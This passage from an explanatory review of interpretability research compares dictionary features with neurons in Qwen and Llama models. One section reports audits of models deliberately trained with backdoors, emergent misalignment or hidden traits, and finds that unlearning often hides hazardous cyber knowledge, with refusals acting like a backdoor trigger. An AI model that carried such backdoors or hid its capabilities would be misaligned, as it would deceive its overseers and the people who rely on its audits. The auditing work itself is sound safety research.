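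Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly unfair to dictionaries. They labelled features using the tags that people add to questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, which Wu and colleagues had used as a reference. Steering still didn't match prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each site, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards whatever concepts were on their list. The result therefore shows that some features steer well, but not that a dictionary will have a good one for the concept a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model.

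In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested dictionaries on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the classifier had not seen in training. Linear probes did better than the dictionaries and took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

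All these comparisons begin with a concept and labelled examples of it, which is the situation probes are designed for. The usual reply is the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their supervised methods require the concepts to be known beforehand.

In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes, so doing worse than probes is weak evidence about whether the features are right. A commenter added that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's. If a model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent that nearly always agrees with harmful intent, a feature for that concept will do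 worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but it could still better predict what the model will do.

One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a somewhat worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concept. Several other failed applications and known defects such as absorption also contributed to this researcher's change of mind. I find the reply a convincing argument against the claim that dictionaries give a crisp and complete description, but it doesn't settle whether they are useful for exploration.

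The evidence that features help with exploration is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues made no progress on line breaking with probes until they learned from features what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also made two discoveries with features. One feature, active on ungrammatical sentences, often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the labels were wrong, about 25 percent according to a panel of three language models. Another feature separated AI-written from human-written text in a second dataset, but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

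In both cases, the researchers later found that an ordinary probe would have revealed the same thing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for dictionaries disappeared after a serious search for a better baseline. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the grammar feature was still more accurate than the probe, which had learned from the wrong labels.

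Discovery therefore needs separate tests, in which researchers look for an unknown property of a model with and without a dictionary. Marks mentions one such auditing game, in which searching the training data by meaning was a strong competitor. Differences between seeds would matter less here, because a feature that appears in only one run out of nine can still give researchers an idea to test by other means.

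### What the reconstruction leaves out

A probe on the original activations has another advantage over a probe on features, which is that it has access to everything in the vector. A dictionary divides each activation vector into two parts:

*x* = *x̂* + *e*

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction and *e* is the reconstruction error. The rest of the model receives *e*, but anyone who reads only the features doesn't see it.

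A dictionary with a small reconstruction error can still omit information that affects a later neuron. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the user means harm. If the two numbers are independent and each takes its two values equally often, their variances are 100 and 1. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first number explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99 percent. But the activation of a later neuron with weights (0, 5) depends only on the second number, which the dictionary leaves out.

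Training minimises the squared error, which favours patterns that are large or common. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the missing features were mostly rare. If real dictionaries behave the same way, rare but dangerous behaviours are among the most likely to depend on the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Better reconstruction doesn't reliably solve this. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing under standard conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

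The error can also distort tests of single features. Suppose a model gives the next word "toll" a score of 8. Replacing the original vector with its reconstruction lowers the score to 6.5, and also removing the bridge feature lowers it to 6. Comparing 6 with 8 would attribute all 2 points to the feature, although 1.5 of them come from the reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the reconstruction's scores with and without the feature, which gives a difference of 0.5.

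Jørgensen and Hansen, like Templeton and colleagues, instead add the error back when they change a feature. This keeps the model closer to its normal state, but the error may contain some of the same information as the feature and make up for the feature's removal. Running the test with and without the error would help detect this. If removing the bridge feature changes the answer only when the error is also missing, the error probably contains information about the bridge.

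## What single neurons do in Qwen and Llama models

Researchers who study a model's own neurons avoid several of these problems. Their method has no reconstruction error, and two teams studying the same model study the same neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of learned features. People turned to dictionaries mainly because they couldn't work out what most neurons in a language model did. Since October 2026, Cammarata and others have argued that better tools now let researchers work this out.

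### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automatically explain neurons in the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score depended on how closely these predictions matched the real activations. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

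A low score could mean that a neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 had written a poor explanation. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed the second possibility by training a model with 8 billion parameters to write explanations cheaply. They published one for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On automated tests, the explanations were about as good as a human expert's. But this doesn't tell us how many of the neurons have a clear meaning, because an expert would also do badly on a neuron that had none.

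In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's essay reports that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters, but presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

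The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent partly reflects a change in measurement. The 2023 score required accurate predictions of a neuron's activations, whereas the audit required judging that the activations had one main function. The audit also counted each neuron's two poles separately, so each explanation had less to cover. And GPT-2 is much older than Qwen3-32B, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

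### What counts as one job

Cammarata says the 90 percent depends on the threshold above which an activation counts. One neuron in the essay responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, lowering the threshold mostly adds related things like these and seldom makes a readable neuron unreadable.

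Researchers can set the threshold at a top percentage of a neuron's activations or at a fraction of its highest activation, and the choice matters most for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to the Titanic, which comes up on 10 of every million tokens. The strongest 1 percent of its activations would cover 10,000 of those million tokens, and at least 9,990 of them would be about something else. A cut-off at half its highest activation might leave only the 10. For a neuron that responds to commas, the strongest 1 percent could easily all be commas. Cammarata is therefore somewhat against using one standard for all neurons and prefers to use each neuron's own range. That is sensible for understanding a particular neuron, but it makes the overall percentage harder for others to reproduce.

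What counts as "one thing" is also a matter of choice, for example when a neuron responds to closely related idioms in two languages. The software used in the audit also missed some connections because it processed only the text before each activation. It flagged some activations of the Titanic neuron as unrelated to the neuron's main function, but many of them came just before the word "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

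Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, which the reanalysis of InceptionV1 suggested for image models. In one language-model example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This is a claim about training, so researchers can check it by following a neuron through copies of the model saved during training. Without those copies, it is easy to see connections that aren't there. A useful control would be to mix the inputs of two different neurons and ask the same judge to connect them. If the judge found a plausible chain nearly as often as it does for one neuron's inputs, the chains would be poor evidence that a neuron's inputs belong together.

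### Removing the weakest 92 percent

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They tested three reasons why neurons might be the wrong thing to study. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role of their own, they might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active.

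They began by removing weak activations. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains the numbers. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them, and the Goodfire team kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations and raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.)

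The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so permanently removing 92 percent of the neurons would damage the model. The Titanic neuron, for instance, would be among the weak ones on nearly all text but among the strong ones when the text mentioned the ship.

A 2.9 percent rise in loss can be minor or serious, depending on how it is spread across tokens. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct next token. If the loss is normally 2, it rises by 0.058. If it rose equally on every token, *p* would fall by about 6 percent, which few users would notice. If the whole rise came from one token in a hundred, *p* would be about 330 times smaller on those tokens.

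An average over ordinary text can therefore hide serious damage to a particular ability. Reasoning seems to be an example, since Tigges and colleagues restored it with double-negative activations, in which a neuron's gate and input readings are both negative. Such activations tend to be small because Swish never goes below about −0.28.

For most purposes, though, strong activations matter most. The team found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which happens on about 6 percent of tokens. The stronger the activation, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely the team could describe it. This partly justifies Cammarata's decision to set weak activations aside.

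### Colorado and tornadoes

To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each of its important activations and which later neurons each activation affected. They grouped activations with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for almost all of their effect. The others had a few modes, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

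Comparing a neuron's connections is a better test than judging whether its inputs seem related. If two groups of passages activate the neuron through different earlier neurons and affect different later ones, they are separate modes, even if people can think of a link between them. The number of modes still depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one.

One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The link could be spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", or subject matter, since Colorado gets tornadoes. Testing the neuron on "desperado" and "hurricane" would help to tell which. In either case, "Colorado" is a good short description, and the neuron is quite close to the ideal of one neuron per concept. But someone who used it to search for text about the state would occasionally get text about tornadoes elsewhere.

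### Predicting a neuron from its description

The team had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Other models then used the descriptions in several tests.

In the detection test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy comparison. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so the judge could do well on a Colorado neuron even if the description left out whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

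A judge can also score 95 percent when most of its picks are wrong, if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose 100 of 100,000 passages activate the neuron, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both on those passages and on the rest. It correctly picks 95 of the 100, but it also wrongly picks 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2 percent of its picks are right. The judge's real errors may not be spread this evenly, but we can't rule this out from the score alone.

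Detection scores also vary widely with the model and the method. In a similar test in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then sorted ten active passages from ten inactive ones. In a model designed to keep only its largest activations, 100 randomly chosen neurons had an average score of 0.866. Examples included a neuron for planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and one for the moral at the end of a story. The average was 43 percent higher than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, which puts the ordinary model at about 0.61, when guessing would give 0.5. Goodfire's higher figure might come from a larger model, from the agents' experiments or from the way the model's experts divide up the text.

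Tigges and colleagues also had a model simulate a neuron by predicting its activation at each token from the description alone. They replaced the real neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much this repaired the damage caused by switching the neuron off. For strong activations, it repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. For example, if switching off a neuron does 100 units of damage and at most 80 can be repaired in this set-up, 73 percent is about 58 units.

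Simulation is more demanding than detection because the model has to predict the correct activation strength at each word. It also shows whether errors in a description affect the rest of the network, which a score for matching activations would not show.

In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the language-model equivalent of feature visualisation. It is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most strongly, but like feature visualisation, it shows little about weaker activations or rare modes such as tornadoes.

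The choice of text could affect all of these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mostly for when a model does something unexpected, so explanations should be tested on unusual text. The post suggests nonsense, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the instructions companies give their models, and artificial patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

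I think this is the right standard for safety work. It is stricter than the detection test, because a judge who knows that a passage is about Colorado can already guess much of what the model will write next.

### What a neuron adds to the output

When a neuron activates, it adds a vector to the residual stream, so a description of what activates it covers only half of what it does. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, focused on this vector. They interpreted it with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

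The "John" neuron described at the beginning looks polysemantic if you judge it by its inputs, but its output has the same effect for the Gospel writer and the password cracker. The automatic description from Choi, Huang and colleagues doesn't mention "John" because it covers only what activates the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Such a neuron would be an obstacle because whenever it was active, later layers would receive both concepts, whether or not both were relevant.

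However, the two Johns have only the word "John" in common, so this neuron would be little help to a researcher who wanted to know whether the model was processing the New Testament. The result supports the claim that neurons have readable effects, but it doesn't show that those effects correspond to the concepts people want to find. It also can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90 percent, which counts poles and takes their inputs into account.

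Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers don't have to learn a new set of meanings for every layer. This addresses another old objection to neurons, that different layers might represent the same concept differently, which would make it hard to relate a neuron that promotes "Texas" in layer 6 to one that does the same in layer 21. It also answers a question left open by the Dallas circuit, where the model could use a neuron's output many layers later.

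Facts are harder to tie to single neurons, because the model can recall the same fact in several ways. Suppose six neurons each add 1 point to the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, and the rest of the model subtracts 3, leaving a lead of 3 points. Switching off any two of the six leaves the answer unchanged, and the model switches to the rival only after losing four. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

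Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. If the fact were in superposition, we would expect many of the neurons to have no obvious connection with it. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, but an engineer would have to find most of the paths to edit or delete it.

### Neurons as detectors, steering tools and evidence

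Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their effects on the output, without labelled examples or training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did. They usually detected it less well than trained classifiers, but they matched trained methods at steering.

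The detection result is much like the one for dictionaries, which also did worse than probes when labels were available. Neurons are already part of the model, so a developer could use them to look for a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples. For a well-known kind of harm, a trained classifier is still the better choice. Matching trained steering methods is also a modest achievement, because several of them did much worse than ordinary prompts in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

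Neurons were probably most useful for examining finetuned models. Finetuning trains a model further from its existing weights, so each neuron is still recognisably the same one afterwards and can be compared before and after. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on models that had been given bad behaviour on purpose. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

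They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone might be able to recover it. Where the forgetting carried over to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor, with certain inputs triggering the refusal to answer correctly. This finding doesn't depend on what percentage of neurons have one job.

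### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article of 19 October, lists several critical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and one that leaves the hard problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, thinks the essay misleads the public about how far the field has come. By Hilton's estimate, researchers so far understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. In the *International Business Times*, Jim Manzon reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

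These remarks came before the November studies. "Hunch" was a fair description of an essay whose main numbers came from preliminary audits, but it is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests. Potts's other point and Hilton's point still hold. Hilton's 0.01 percent doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because a researcher could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still understand very little of what the network computes with them.

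Nanda's reaction also reflects a change in what some researchers want from interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their DeepMind team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on practical safety problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to mainly try to break models down into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words. For teams with these priorities, Shone and Dunlap's audits are more relevant than the share of neurons with one job.

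Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far. The essay was not a full solution, and it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* comes from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai capped the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token uses the whole MLP block, and six were mixtures of experts.

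In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
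| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share suggests that neurons in larger models are more specialised, which fits Cammarata's account of broad neurons dividing into narrower ones. The absolute number matters more for fully explaining a prediction. If each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear ten-word description, the descriptions for one token would total nearly three million words.

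The Dallas circuit had far fewer neurons (257) because it included only those with a noticeable effect on one answer. Researchers with a specific question may therefore need to read only a few hundred descriptions, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't narrow down the neurons this way.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8 percent leaves something out. The Qwen model has a shared expert that processes every token, and the Goodfire team left it untouched. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and the model then needs only 12 percent to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. It is still sparser than the largest Gemma model, but by less than the original figures suggest.

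The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will respond mainly to code, even if they would also respond to many other things. To test this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

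None of this tests the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main function, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if every one of them were perfectly clear. inneratom-ai plans to test the claim in a separate study with labelled neurons.

### Readable neurons in combination

Even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't show how the model combines them. Suppose one neuron represents "capital" and another "Texas". A gated neuron in a later layer might read the first with its gate weights and the second with its input weights. If one reading is 3 and the other is 0, the later neuron's activation is 0. If both are 3, it is 2.86 × 3, or about 8.6. The later neuron is active only when both concepts are present, but someone would have to look at the weights between the neurons to learn this, because the labels "capital" and "Texas" don't show it.

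This example isn't a problem for Cammarata, because a later neuron represents the combination and is itself readable, perhaps as "the capital of Texas". The harder cases are combinations that have no neuron of their own, as with the 28 neurons that Llama uses for addition. Each can be described accurately by its period, such as 10 or 20, but the sum depends on an angle that the neurons in a group determine only together, so accurate descriptions of all 28 neurons would not include a sum such as 14.

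*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines how much learned features add to what researchers can find by reading the neurons. Many transcoder features were "neurons in disguise", with the same input and output directions as a single neuron and nearly the same activations. The strongest neurons also explained most of the MLP's computation and were about as interpretable as the features. The remaining features varied between training runs and poorly matched how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, so many of them may reflect the training method more than the model.

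But those remaining features also included many interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own. They could be patterns the model uses, or combinations that make sense to people and happen to be easy to read from the activations. As with probes, researchers would have to intervene on them to find out which.

Naming a combination is also hard, because a description can fit the overlap between its members quite well and still be too broad to identify it. Zhang and colleagues took 37 pairs of sparse autoencoder features and wrote a short rule for the tokens that activated both members of each pair. They then collected all the tokens that fit the rule and looked for the features that best covered them. In 24 of the 37 pairs, this led to a third, much broader feature. Of the broader features that a language model judged, about half had an unrelated meaning. For one pair, the rule was about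 farming terms, but the feature it led to responded to everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The experiment used learned features, but the same could happen with neurons.

How often models need such combinations may depend on how many concepts they represent. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) analyses this mathematically for an idealised network in which each input contains only a few distinct concepts and activations can't be negative. The best arrangement gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons. Otherwise, it spreads concepts over many neurons, but a method like a sparse autoencoder can still recover them.

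Llama and Qwen don't meet the second condition because their neurons can be negative, although treating each pole separately brings them closer to meeting it. Nobody knows whether they have enough neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752, or about 918,000 poles. Templeton and colleagues found about 12 million living features in a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If those features were all separate concepts, a model of Llama's size would have enough neurons for only a small fraction of them. But many were probably narrower versions of one another, like the eleven for San Francisco, and a model could represent most of those by combining a few readable neurons.

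*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that neurons, features, circuits and the overall shape of the activations describe a network at different scales. These descriptions don't exclude one another. A researcher can accept that the Colorado neuron is readable and still need the circle to explain how a model represents the days of the week.
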